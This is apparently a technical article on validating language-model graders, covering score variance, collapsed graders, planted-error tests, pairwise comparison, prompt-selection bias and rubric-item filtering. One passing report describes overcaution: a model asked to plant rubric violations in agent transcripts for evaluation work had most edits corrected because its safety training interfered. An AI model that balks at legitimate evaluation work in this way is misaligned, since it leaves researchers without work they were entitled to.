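Grading each output more than once shows how much of the spread in scores comes from differences between the outputs and how much is random. In the invented data below, two graders each scored five answers twice.

| Answer | Grader C, two runs | Grader D, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| 2 | 4, 5 | 5, 5 |
| 3 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| 4 | 5, 4 | 4, 4 |
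| 5 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |

Both graders gave eight 4s and two 5s, so all four counts are identical. But grader D gave both of its 5s to the same answer, while grader C never repeated one. With k runs, the calculation is

variance due to outputs = variance of the answers' mean scores − repeat variance / k

share due to outputs = variance due to outputs / (variance due to outputs + repeat variance)

Repeat variance is the average variance among scores for the same answer. For grader C it is 0.2, and the variance of the mean scores is 0.075. Subtracting half the repeat variance from the variance of the means gives the variance due to outputs, 0.075 − 0.1 = −0.025. This counts as zero, so there is no sign that grader C's scores reflect any difference between the answers. For grader D the repeat variance is zero, and the share of variance due to outputs is 100%. Five answers are too few for a real check,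 but regrading 200 random answers three times takes only 600 calls and no human labels. If a grader gives every answer the same score every time, the share is 0/0, which is undefined.

Sunkavalli did this on a larger scale, with each of the 12 models scoring every essay three times. The variation divided as follows.

| Source of variation | Share of total variance |
|---|---|
| Essays answering the same exam question | 56.7% |
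| Severity of the grader | 16.7% |
| Grader's reaction to particular essays | 14.3% |
| Repeated grading | 7.8% |
| Exam question | 3.5% |
| Grader's reaction to particular questions | 1.0% |

Differences in severity between graders don't affect the spread within one grader's scores. With those differences excluded, about 91% of the variance was stable across repeats. These graders were not giving nearly every essay the same score, but their scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.47 to 0.56. Stable differences between scores may reflect essay length or another irrelevant feature, so a large share of variance due to outputs doesn't establish validity. The shares also depend on the sample of essays. Sunkavalli sampled evenly across the range of human scores, and expects that in an ordinary random sample the essays would have accounted for a larger share of the variance and the graders'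 severity for a smaller one.

The temperature setting, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's output, also affects the result. Sunkavalli ran the models at a temperature of 0.7, and that choice accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeats. At temperature 0, even a nearly collapsed grader may repeat its few unusual scores exactly and get a share close to 100%. Rewording the rubric between runs makes it harder for a grader to pass the test just by repeating its scores.

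The Rasch separation index expresses the same comparison as a ratio:

G = standard deviation of the outputs' quality estimates, after removing error / typical standard error of one estimate

Reliability is G² / (1 + G²), so a G of 2 means a reliability of 0.80. By a common rule of thumb, the scores can distinguish (4G + 1) / 3 quality levels, which is 3 when G is 2. Calculated the same way from raw scores, G is about 3.1 for a typical grader in Sunkavalli's study, which gives four to five levels. If G is below 1, error is larger than the real differences between outputs.

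The index G is easy to misread because Rasch programs report one value for the outputs and another for the raters. A high value is good for outputs, but for raters it means they clearly differ in severity. Running the same grader more times also raises G for the outputs, but it can't remove that grader's consistent mistakes.

### Equal quality or a collapsed grader?

In all of these checks, low variance can mean either that the grader has collapsed or that the outputs really are alike. For example, if 98% of answers are good, a perfect grader's verdicts have an entropy of 0.14 bits, hardly more than grader B's 0.12.

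*Judging the Judges* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of school science materials, shows how this can make a very lenient grader look excellent. Three language models scored 12 curriculum units on nine rubric items, from 0 to 3, giving 108 scores per model and 324 in all. Two science education experts then marked whether they agreed with each score.

| Grader | Mean score (of 3) | Expert agreement with scores |
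|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.96 | 87.1% |
| GPT-4o | 2.81 | 84.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.18 | 37.0% |

Gemini, the most lenient grader, had the highest agreement, but the researchers had selected all 12 units for their high quality. Gemini's mean score was 2.96, so it must have given a 3 at least 95% of the time. If the experts were judging only the numbers, a program that gave every item a 3 would have reached roughly 83 to 92% agreement.

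Claude's lower scores may have reflected real weaknesses in the units or indiscriminate harshness, and the study included no poor units that could help distinguish the two. The experts' judgements were also a weak standard, because kappa between the experts ranged from about 0.29 to 0.49 depending on the subject, and they saw each model's score before giving their opinion. The results support using Gemini's scores on excellent materials, which hardly need them, but don't show that Gemini would give a bad lesson a low score.

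In a Rwandan study, scores on one rubric item did not vary. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026, npj Digital Medicine) compared five language-model graders with six Rwandan doctors. The graders and doctors rated answers to community health workers' questions on 11 dimensions, each from 1 to 5. The methods section describes the sample as 524 query-response pairs, while the discussion mentions about 3,000 responses. These figures are consistent if most of the 524 questions had six answers, five from language models and one from a clinician.

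Nearly all the graders gave every answer a perfect score on the demographic bias dimension, but the doctors did not. The problem did not extend to the related dimension of understanding the local context, so it was not a general failure to process the answers. Repeating the grading would not have exposed the problem, because runs of the same grader agreed almost perfectly, with an average kappa of 0.90 across the dimensions.

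High scores for avoiding bias aren't suspicious in themselves. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes*, a Kenyan study, ratings on this measure averaged 4.86 for clinicians' answers and 4.91 to 4.94 for language models' answers. Perhaps most medical answers contain little demographic bias. In the Rwandan study, the grader's high scores suggest a collapse because doctors gave lower ratings.

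Williams and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that the models cannot recognise biased content. The dimension was called "Potential for Demographic Bias", but its question asked how well an answer avoided bias, so some doctors may have given low scores to answers they considered unbiased. Discussion between raters should have caught many of these mistakes, but the researchers did not keep the original scores. They also concede that a model may sometimes be closer to the truth than the doctors. Answers with deliberately planted bias would test the models more directly.

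The study's rule for deciding whether a grader matched the doctors could also miss one that gives nearly every answer the same score. The rule counted a grader as equivalent on a dimension if its expected score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of the doctors'. Claude 4.1 Opus, the best grader, met this standard on 4 of the 11 dimensions, but a grader that gave every answer the doctors' average score would meet it on all 11. Comparing averages therefore needs a separate check on how much the grader's scores vary.

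### What labelled failures can settle

A few bad outputs resolve much of the ambiguity. Suppose a grader passes every one of n randomly chosen outputs that people have labelled as failures. The one-sided 95% upper bound on its specificity is

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a grader catches none of three failures, the upper bound on its catch rate is 0.63. A grader that catches 63% of bad outputs would still miss three in a row about 5% of the time, so 0 out of 3 is weak evidence of collapse. Catching none of 12 lowers the bound to 0.22, which is too low for the grader to be a useful gate, and catching none of 30 would lower it to about 0.10. Grader B caught 1 of 12, so its bound is 0.34. The formula assumes that the failures are representative of the bad outputs the grader will be given. If they are unusually subtle, the grader will look worse than it is.

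If a random sample of 60 labelled outputs contains no failures, the same formula puts the failure rate at no more than about 5%. Nearly uniform scores would then be reasonable. The grader would still be untested on bad outputs, so the team should not rely on it to catch them if the system later gets worse.

If the grader scores on a scale, the team can compare its average score for answers that people passed with its average for answers they failed. Scores that vary little can still help tell good answers from bad ones. If the clustered grader gave its few 3s only to bad answers, a 3 would be a useful warning. But if good and bad answers both averaged about 4, rescaling the scores would not make them useful.

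Testing for central tendency needs more care, because random errors in human labels can produce the same pattern. An essay with a very high human score probably deserved a good one but may also have had a generous rater. An accurate grader would therefore tend to score such essays below the human score, and essays with very low human scores above it. In Sunkavalli's Brazilian data, graders averaged 62 points above the human score on the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points below it on the strongest fifth, but some of that pattern comes from random errors in the human scores.

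The remedy is to group outputs by one rater's score and compare the grader's scores with those of a second rater, whose errors are independent. Sunkavalli did this on four ASAP essay sets, in which each essay has two scores. The compression persisted in two sets, was absent in the third and reversed in the fourth. Teams with two labels per output can run the same check, although with 60 outputs they would detect only severe compression.

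### Scales, descriptions and examples

A coarse scale can force a grader to give different outputs the same score. Vague levels can have the same effect, because if the difference between a 4 and a 5 is unclear, the grader may give one of them by default. Replacing labels like "good" and "very good" with specific requirements is an obvious first step, but there is little direct evidence on how much it helps.

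Williams and colleagues contrast their results with HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, which breaks each case into specific yes-or-no requirements. The HealthBench team reported that GPT-4.1 matched human raters on all 34 requirements evaluated. The two studies differed in their questions, answers, models and human standards, so the rubric may explain only part of the difference in results. A grader can also give nearly every output the same score on yes-or-no items, as grader B did.

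Giving the grader scored examples has more direct support. Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-5 thirty scored clock drawings, five for each level. Its accuracy on the best drawings rose from 22% to 52%, and its average error fell from 0.67 to 0.56 points. Accuracy on the worst drawings rose only from 35% to 41%, so about 60% of them still received too high a score. The researchers also removed the medical language from the prompt, in case it was making the model cautious. Accuracy on the best drawings fell to 5%, so context about the task seems to help. Scored examples don't always solve the problem, however, since the Rwandan graders had four of them as well as the full rubric.

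Grading each rubric item in a separate call can reduce halo, where a general impression makes an output's item scores too similar. Sunkavalli tried this with six cheaper models. After accounting for essay quality, the median correlation between item scores fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with five of the six models showing a decrease. This helps if the items are supposed to measure different things, but it multiplies the number of calls and doesn't by itself make a grader more accurate.

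### Expected scores from token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each score it could write, but ordinary grading keeps only the score it writes. Suppose a grader gives one answer a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 5, and another answer a 70% chance of a 4 and a 30% chance of a 3. Both would usually get a 4, but their expected scores are 4.1 and 3.7.

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses these expected scores. The grader scores each answer on a finer scale, such as 100 points. The method then averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, and converts the result back to the original scale. The researchers measured how often a grader's scores for two answers conflicted with its own direct comparison of them. For Llama-3.1-70B, using expected scores on the original five-point scale lowered this rate from 23.3%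 to 17.1%, and the full method lowered it to 14.9%. For GPT-4o, the full method lowered the rate from 28.0% to 22.6%.

Part of the improvement follows from how the researchers defined a conflict. Two answers with the same score count as conflicting whenever the direct comparison has a winner, and expected scores are rarely equal. Even breaking ties at random would remove about half of these conflicts. The gain in accuracy was much smaller. GPT-4o's TrustJudge score was closer than its ordinary score to the human-verified one 50.3% of the time on the five-point scale, which is no better than chance, and 55.6% of the time on the 100-point scale.

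The test data were evenly balanced across score levels, so the results don't show how the method performs when most outputs are good. Expected scores also can't separate good answers from bad ones if the grader assigns a 5 the same probability, close to 1, for both.

Using the scores to select training data helped somewhat. Llama-3.1-8B won 24.2% of comparisons on a standard benchmark after training on preferences chosen with 100-point expected scores, compared with 20.9% when ordinary five-point scores were used. After adjusting for answer length, the win rates were 20.5% and 19.1%. GPT-4o judged these comparisons, so they are not evidence that people would see an improvement.

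The paper's printed formula applies an exponential function to the probabilities, although the text describes converting them to logits first. On a five-point scale, this would turn a score of 5 given with 100% probability into about 3.5, and a score of 1 given with 100% probability into about 2.5, creating the compression that the team wants to remove. Dividing each score's probability by the total for all valid scores avoids this. If a model's provider doesn't supply the probabilities, averaging the scores from several runs at a temperature above zero gives a rough substitute.

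### Comparing outputs in pairs

Pairwise comparison asks the grader which of two outputs is better, so it can't give both a 4. It can still call a tie or favour whichever output comes first. A common precaution is to run each comparison in both orders and count conflicting results as a tie. The final results can then contradict each other, such as when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. With GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found at least one contradiction in 11.7% of groups of four outputs.

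Their alternative adds up the probabilities of a win, loss and tie from both orders and takes the most likely result. It cut the contradictions to 2.8%. Agreement with human-verified preferences also rose, from 78.7% to 81.5% for GPT-4o and from 72.1% to 78.9% for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

Comparing every pair among 2,000 answers would take almost two million comparisons, or twice that if each pair is judged in both orders. A team can instead compare each answer with a few fixed reference answers. If people have judged a reference to be only just acceptable, it also serves as a rough pass mark. Without such a reference, pairwise results can rank answers but can't determine which ones should pass, because a dangerous answer may still beat another dangerous answer.

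## Testing a grader with planted errors

When a grader gives answers similar scores, a team can change the answers to find out whether the grader has collapsed or the answers really are alike in quality. The team takes an answer that careful raters have passed, inserts a single error and checks whether the score falls. It also makes a change that doesn't affect quality, such as a new layout, and checks that the score stays the same. The team knows which version is worse because it added the error, so it gets labelled failures without searching for them.

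*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) takes the idea of planting errors from mutation testing, in which programmers put small faults into working code and check whether their tests fail.

### Groups that are known to differ

Psychologists use a similar method when they lack a trusted score for each person. In known-groups validation, they give a test to groups that should differ, such as a depression questionnaire to people with and without a diagnosis of depression. If both groups score about the same, the questionnaire probably doesn't measure depression. A clear difference is weaker evidence that it does, because the groups may also differ in age, income or physical health.

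*FinProBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies this logic to rubrics for financial work that a language model writes from real professional documents. An automated check requires each rubric to score an expert's document clearly differently from degraded or model-written alternatives. A reviewer (another language model in the paper's experiments) then applies the rubric to documents of known quality to check that it separates them, identifies where the weaker ones fall short and gives no points for superficial compliance. All 20 rubrics in the benchmark passed the automated check, but the paper gives no scores for the degraded versions, so readers can't judge how large the separation was.

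The comparison with model-written work is also hard to interpret. Each task's rubric was based partly on the expert's own document, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this made the expert almost certain to win. For their main results they instead used rubrics drawn from other documents of the same type. The experts' documents then averaged 73.7 out of 100 and those of three AI agents averaged 69.6 to 70.3, with overlapping intervals. Either the grading missed real differences or the agents' work was about as good as the experts'. Planted errors avoid this ambiguity because one version has deliberately been made worse, while its topic, style and length stay almost the same.

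### Building the pairs

The types of error should come from failures the system has actually produced. In the running example, the team would read the 12 bad answers and sort their faults into groups, such as wrong figures or missing deadlines. It can still use those 12 answers for validation, as long as nobody changes the grader after reading them. A team with no labelled failures can start from user complaints.

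Each edit should change only one thing, and change it completely. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tried to remove single facts from clinical notes. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. Another option is to leave the answer unchanged and alter the source it should match. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), a language model changes one fact the answer depends on and rewrites every source passage that states or implies it.

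Planted errors should also vary in how they affect an answer's length. If every error shortened the answer, a grader that gave longer answers higher scores would seem to detect errors. *BabelJudge* (2026) therefore includes an edit that repeats sentences, which makes an answer longer and worse.

A person then has to confirm each edit, ideally without knowing which version is the original. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which a language model writes the edits and people review them. When the model was asked to add rubric violations to 16 transcripts of AI agents, reviewers had to correct 14, largely because the model's safety training interfered. On three simpler benchmarks, the reviewers accepted all the edits unchanged.

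The grader should receive the two versions in separate calls, in shuffled order and with no sign that they are a pair. If it saw both together, it could look for the difference, which is much easier than finding an error in a single answer. If the grader gives scores instead of verdicts, the team should decide in advance how large a drop counts as detecting the error. The team can also plant errors of increasing severity, as in *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), which uses five levels and checks whether factuality scores fall from one level to the next.

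### Forty pairs and two graders

In this invented example, the team takes 40 of the 44 good answers that both graders passed and makes two new versions of each, one with a planted error and one with a harmless edit. The table shows how often each grader changed its verdict to "fail".

| Edit | Pairs | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Wrong eligibility rule | 10 | 9 | 1 |
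| Contradiction | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Missing deadline | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| All planted errors | 40 | 31 | 3 |
| Harmless edits | 40 | 2 | 0 |

Grader B detects 3 of the 40 errors (7.5%, with an exact 95% interval of about 2% to 20%), and grader A detects 31 (77.5%, 62% to 89%). The team can now rule out the possibility that grader B passed nearly everything only because nearly everything was good.

The detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since a grader that changed its verdict at random would also "detect" many errors. Grader A raised 2 false alarms on 40 harmless edits, a rate of 5% (interval 0.6% to 17%). Grader B raised none, but only because it hardly ever fails any output.

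The results for single error types are less certain. Grader A caught 3 of 10 missing deadlines (interval 7% to 65%) and all 10 wrong figures (69% to 100%). Ten pairs per type can reveal a large weakness but not measure it precisely. In the study by Dev and colleagues, three graders each recognised 14 of the 16 planted violations (62% to 98%) and a fourth recognised 11 (41% to 89%). These intervals overlap too much to rank the graders.

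If the team doesn't restrict the originals to answers that the grader passed, it also has to count changes in the wrong direction. Ghafouri uses a measure called paired discrimination:

Δ = (pairs where only the altered version fails − pairs where only the original fails) / all pairs

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a language model wrote pairs of responses, one satisfying a rubric item and one violating it, which yielded 493 usable pairs. Another model graded them. Its verdict changed in the right direction in 186 pairs (37.7%) and in the wrong direction in 88 (17.8%), so Δ is only 0.20. Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about today's best graders.

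### Some errors are much harder to detect

Ghafouri planted 416 errors of eight types in logs of AI agents working with patient records, and made 60 harmless edits. Six openly available language models graded every log. When they were given only the agent's final answer, they wrongly marked 56% of the correct logs as failures, and Δ was about zero. When they were also given the agent's actions, reasoning and retrieved data, the false-alarm rate fell to 6% and Δ rose to 0.75. If a grader misses an error, a team should therefore check that it had the information needed to find the error before concluding that the grader is at fault.

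Even with the full log, detection varied widely by type of error. The models caught 84% of errors overall, including 93% to 99% of wrong patients, doses, units and codes, and 95% of skipped laboratory tests, but only 49% of cases in which the agent reported a value that contradicted the record. In nine of 40 reviewed explanations for "safe" verdicts, the model noted the contradiction but did not treat it as a reason to fail the log. A clearer rubric might correct those nine verdicts.

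Ghafouri also calculates that if 1% of logs contained an error, only 25% of the best model's warnings would be correct.

Omissions can be even harder to detect. Fox and colleagues tested eight grader designs on 495 pairs of clinical notes. They measured how often each design scored the flawed note below its correct counterpart, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.50. The designs reached 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. Two designs that gave a yes-or-no verdict on completeness flagged 40% to 42% of notes with omissions, but also 32% of complete ones.

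Their explanation is that an omission leaves no text to check. Listing the facts in the consultation transcript and looking for each one in the note helped. One version of this method flagged 24.6% of notes with omissions and 2.7% of complete notes. This improved reliability, but the method still missed about three-quarters of the notes with omissions. A test set containing only wrong figures would not have revealed the difficulty with omissions.

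### Two conditions for a valid grader

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, turn the two kinds of edit into two conditions. A valid grader must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the measured quality unchanged, and must change its verdict when a minimal edit alters that quality. Invariance, S, is the share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same. Sensitivity, R, is the share of meaningful edits after which it changes. (This R is different from the diagnostic sensitivity reported for graders A and B.)

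S and R can vary independently. A grader that passes everything has S = 1 and R = 0, and one that changes its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Averaging the two numbers would give both graders 0.5, so Chen and colleagues report S and R side by side. They say earlier work on graders had not tested the second condition. That claim is too strong, because *MAWILE* (2026) cites FBI, a 2024 study that planted errors in answers to see whether graders detected them.

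The experiment was about whether scientific claims go beyond the evidence. "Scope" edits made a claim cover more cases, for example by changing "some" to "all". "Strength" edits made a claim firmer without changing which cases it covered, for example by deleting "may". Harmless edits changed the format, tone or clause order. One language model wrote the edits and a model from a different family checked them. Three people then labelled all 478 pairs of original and edited sentences without knowing which was the original.

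The human check kept 246 of the 288 meaningful edits but only 96 of the 190 harmless ones. Most of the rejected harmless edits had made sentences longer. Some phrases that looked like padding, such as "as is well known", added new claims, and the raters disagreed on whether a more detailed description changed a claim.

Seven language models from different companies, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then graded the sentences on a scale. The researchers chose each model's cut-off so that S was at least 0.90. On average, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319, so verdicts changed after 5.5% of harmless edits and about 32% of meaningful ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest R, 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest, 0.093.

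R averaged 0.383 for scope edits and 0.262 for strength edits, a gap of 0.121 with a bootstrap interval from 0.052 to 0.189. Both are kinds of meaningful edit, so the gap does not compare errors with harmless changes. R was higher for scope edits in all seven models, although in one the difference was only 0.003. The categories overlap, however, because the models detected one type of strength edit, deleting the conditions under which an effect occurred, more often than two of the four types of scope edit. Another way of grouping the edits explained the differences slightly better. The low overall sensitivity is therefore a firmer finding than the division into scope and strength.

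Even the low sensitivity needs some qualification, because the raters compared two sentences directly, which makes a small change easier to see, and because a coarse scale can hide a change that a model has detected. In the paper's abstract, the researchers also claim that the two kinds of overstatement respond in opposite ways when a model is told to be accurate, but in the results section they report that they have not measured this.

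In the same paper, the researchers examined how much agreement with public labels proves. They trained simple programs on surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting, and tested them on five public label sets. On the four sets that contain pairs of answers, the programs picked the labelled winner 55% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The highest figure, 67.4%, was for human votes in MT-Bench. In RewardBench, whose designers had tried to control for length, choosing the shorter answer matched the label 59.7% of the time.

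People may have good reasons to prefer some longer answers, so these results don't show that the labels are wrong. But a grader could reach 65% agreement on MT-Bench without evaluating the content of the answers. A team can run the same check on its own labelled sample by testing how well length alone predicts which answers pass.

### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

The main objection to planted errors is that they may be easier to detect than natural ones, or different in other ways. A planted wrong figure may clash with the rest of an otherwise excellent answer, while a natural error may fit mistaken reasoning throughout the text. Planted errors can also be harder to detect, because a naturally bad answer often has several faults and the grader needs to find only one.

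Human review doesn't fully solve this, because each planted error can look authentic even when the set as a whole is too narrow. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), reviewers mistook 164 of 196 model-written faulty programs for students' work and rated the invented errors as more plausible than real ones. But 68% of the invented errors were of two kinds, while the real errors were more varied and 28% of them fitted no specific category.

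Fox and colleagues provide some evidence that results on planted errors can be too optimistic. Their best simple design scored 0.939 on their own added and altered statements but 0.827 on a separate set of errors labelled by physicians. Part of the drop may be because the second set came without transcripts to check against. The false-alarm rate changed more. One of their graders gave nearly all the correct benchmark notes 10 out of 10, so they flagged any note that scored lower, which produced a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. Only 55.8% of the real notes in which reviewers had found no fault scored 10, so the same rule would have flagged about 44% of them. The original answers in a planted-error test may be cleaner than the good answers a grader normally receives.

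The objection weakens a good result more than a bad one. A grader that misses 37 of 40 plain errors is unlikely to catch subtler ones. If it catches 31, it must still be tested on natural failures, and specificity on those remains the figure to report.

A few natural failures are enough for a rough test of the catch rate measured on planted errors. Grader A caught 9 of the 12 natural failures in the labelled sample, or 75%, close to its 77.5% on planted errors. This comparison depends on the mix of errors. Grader A caught 30% of planted missing deadlines and 93% of the other planted errors. If half of the 12 natural failures were missing deadlines, its expected rate would be 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.93 = 0.62, or about 7 of the 12, which is compatible with the 9 it caught.

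Twelve natural failures are enough to detect only a large difference in catch rates. Without adjusting for error type, the difference from 31 out of 40 would be significant under Fisher's exact test only if the grader caught 5 or fewer of the 12. Even five natural failures can give a warning, because a grader that catches 77.5% of natural failures would catch at most one of the five only about 1% of the time. If the rates differ, the team should read the natural failures that the grader missed and plant more errors like them. It then needs new natural failures to check whether the revised set is more realistic.

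## Validating graders that were built or selected automatically

Programs now do much of the building and revising of graders. A program can try hundreds of versions of a prompt where a person might try five, and each comparison on the labelled sample makes that sample a less trustworthy test of the version that is chosen.

### How automatic building uses up labels

Many graders start from a rubric that a language model writes from the task description. This uses no human labels, so all 60 remain available for validation. If the prompt also includes labelled outputs or reference answers, the model can write rubric items that fit those examples and few others.

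Prompt optimisers rewrite a grader's prompt, measure each version's agreement with human labels and keep the best. *SPEAR* (2026) describes one applied to graders for a hiring assistant. It used 94 labelled outputs from one batch and 130 from a batch collected two weeks later, and the researchers then split the later batch again to check the result on held-out outputs. On BBH, a public set of reasoning problems, they used the same half of the data to compare versions and to report results, so those results are probably too high.

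Other programs keep the instructions unchanged and add labelled examples. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, gave a grader five scored chemistry answers. On 819 held-out decisions, its accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.7%: it corrected 54 decisions and got 32 newly wrong. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports that agreement rose from 0.80 to 0.86 after the researchers used 20 of their 30 labelled samples as examples. They correctly kept the other 10 for testing, but 10 samples are too few to be sure that the gain was real.

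The mix of examples matters too. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports an experiment that changed only the balance of "yes" and "no" examples and kept the graded answers the same. Examples skewed towards "yes" raised the measured accuracy of the answers by 26.8 points on one dataset and 15.6 on another, but did not bring the grader closer to human opinion. An equal skew towards "no" did not cause this harm, although the researchers tried only one such set per dataset. They recommend balanced examples and results from at least four different draws.

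A program can also choose from existing metrics. *AutoMetrics* (2025) describes a system that combines a bank of metrics with newly generated graders and fits them to human feedback. Its tests include tasks that no metric in the bank was designed for. This is a useful precaution, because designers may have tuned an older metric on the same public labels that a team now uses to test it.

### The best of 50 graders

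Suppose a program compares 50 graders on the 60 labelled answers. Each grader agrees with people on 80% of answers in the long run, and their errors are independent. A grader chosen in advance would match 48 of the 60 labels on average, while the best of the 50 would match between 54 and 55 on average, or about 91%. That grader would look better than grader A, which matched 88%, even though none of the 50 is better than a program that passes every answer.

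The table gives the average score of the winner when every candidate's true agreement is 80%.

| Candidates compared | 60 labels | 240 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 86% | 83% |
| 10 | 88% | 84% |
| 50 | 91% | 86% |

Picking the best of many graders inflates Youden's J even more, because J depends heavily on the 12 bad answers. If all 50 graders had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.50, their true J would be 0.40, but the highest measured J would be roughly 0.7, about the same as grader A's.

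Candidates usually differ in quality, so selection does some good. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how far the winner's measured score exceeds its true one:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured scores, and h² is the share of their variance that reflects true differences. κ is the expected maximum of one standard normal draw per candidate, which is 2.25 for 50 candidates. The paper adds a term for labels already used in earlier rounds. If true agreement varied around 80% with a standard deviation of 3 points, h² would be about 0.25. The winner's measured agreement would then be about 93% and its true agreement 83%, so three-quarters of its apparent advantage would be luck.

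Candidates that run on the same model share many errors, which reduces the overstatement. If their measured scores correlated at 0.75 with one another, it would be about half as large.

Revising a single prompt many times has a similar effect. Suppose an edit truly lowers agreement by 5 points, and the measured change has a standard error of 5 points. The edit would still appear to raise agreement 16% of the time, by an average of 2.6 points in those cases. A program that keeps every apparent improvement will therefore keep some harmful edits.

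*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) reports a tuned grader that did worse on new labels. The researchers labelled 540 outputs and used them to tune a prompt for grading faithfulness to the input data, with DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the grader. Its weighted kappa was 0.555 on those labels but only 0.350 on 108 new ones. Kimi, a model they had not used for the tuning, scored 0.712 on the first set and 0.711 on the second, so they made it their main grader. The size of DeepSeek's drop is uncertain with only 108 new labels, but without them the researchers would not have detected it.

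### Testing the winner fairly

The simplest remedy is still a separate validation set, used once on one finished grader. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that this is necessary even though the language model's parameters never change, because choosing among prompts biases the result in the same way as choosing settings for any statistical model.

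A team with only 60 labels can narrow the 50 candidate graders to one using checks that need no labels, such as whether each grader catches planted errors and how often it gives each score. It can then validate that grader on the 60 labels. If the team instead tested three equally good finalists on the labels, the winner's score would still be about four points too high.

Nested resampling applies cross-validation to the whole selection process, so a team can use the same labels to select a grader and estimate agreement without the selection inflating the estimate. With five groups of 12 answers, a program runs the selection on 48 answers, tests the chosen grader on the other 12, and pools the results of the five rounds. For the 50 equal graders above, the pooled agreement would average 80%, which is their true rate. The estimate describes the selection procedure, which may choose a different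 grader each round, rather than the grader the team finally uses. As with any cross-validation, a program has to make every choice.

Another option is to combine the graders instead of choosing one. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), a combination of all 38 graders tested on one benchmark, adjusted with labelled data, predicted the correct labels better than a combination of one grader from each model family. This approach still requires some labels for the adjustment.

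### Why agreement filters favour rubric items that never vary

Language models can write thousands of rubric items, far more than people can check, so some developers keep only the items on which several graders agree. *FinResearchBench II* (2026), a benchmark of financial reports, began with 14,450 items. Three language models applied each item to ten reports, and the benchmark kept only the 3,687 items (25.5%) on which the models agreed for every report.

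Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, derive how quickly such a rule removes items. If each grader errs independently with probability ε, then K graders agree on an output when all of them are right or all are wrong. An item must pass this test for each of M systems:

share of items that survive = [(1 − ε)^K + ε^K]^M

If three graders each have a 10% error rate, the chance that they all agree on one output is 0.729 + 0.001 = 0.73. The chance that they agree on the outputs of all ten systems is 0.73¹⁰ = 0.043, so about 4% of items survive. In the financial benchmark, 25.5% of items survived, which implies an error rate of about 4.5%. At that rate, 6.5% of the same items would survive with 20 systems and 0.4% with 40.

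The formula has no term for how well an item separates good outputs from bad ones, so Chen, Sun and colleagues conclude that unanimity removes useful and useless items at the same rate. But this assumes that graders err equally often on every item. If every report names the company it discusses, graders will rarely disagree about whether it does. They will disagree more often about whether the report's growth assumptions are plausible, which is where reports differ.

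Suppose graders err 1% of the time on constant items, which every report satisfies, and 10% of the time on items that separate the reports. With three graders and ten reports, 74% of the constant items would survive, compared with 4% of the others. A pool that began with equal numbers of each would end up with about 95% constant items.

The data in *CalibratedRubric* fit this account better than the paper's formula does. For sets of ten systems, about 19% of 843 items gave every system the same result. Among items that passed the unanimity rule, about 34% did. Part of the difference may be noise, since a grader's mistakes can make a constant item appear to vary.

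A second filter in *FinResearchBench II* removed 1,087 of the 3,687 items left after the first, because every report got the same result on them. All but 31 of the removed items were ones that every report passed. The gap between the best and worst products grew from 25.6 to 36.4 points, while their order stayed the same. A wider gap makes systems easier to tell apart, but it isn't evidence that the order is right.

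This filter is also crude, because it keeps an item that only the weakest system passes and may delete an important one. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) treats a constant result as a reason to inspect an item, since every attempt may legitimately satisfy a safety requirement. A later system might not, and a rubric without the item would miss the failure.

### How CalibratedRubric chooses items

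*CalibratedRubric* replaces both filters with estimates. It first sorts each query into one of four task types, such as decision support, which determines how the items count towards the score. It then measures how consistently graders can apply each item:

agreement score = (1 + outputs on which all graders agree) / (2 + all outputs graded)

The score is the mean of a Bayesian posterior with a uniform prior. If the graders agree on nine of ten outputs, the score is 10/12 = 0.83, and the item passes the strictest threshold tested, 0.80, whereas a unanimity rule would have rejected it. The method needs at least three graders to be informative about individual items.

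The next step fits a two-parameter item response model, which comes from educational testing:

P(system passes item) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the system's capability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of passing rises with capability. From these, the method calculates how much an item helps to locate a system of a given capability:

item information = a² × P × (1 − P)

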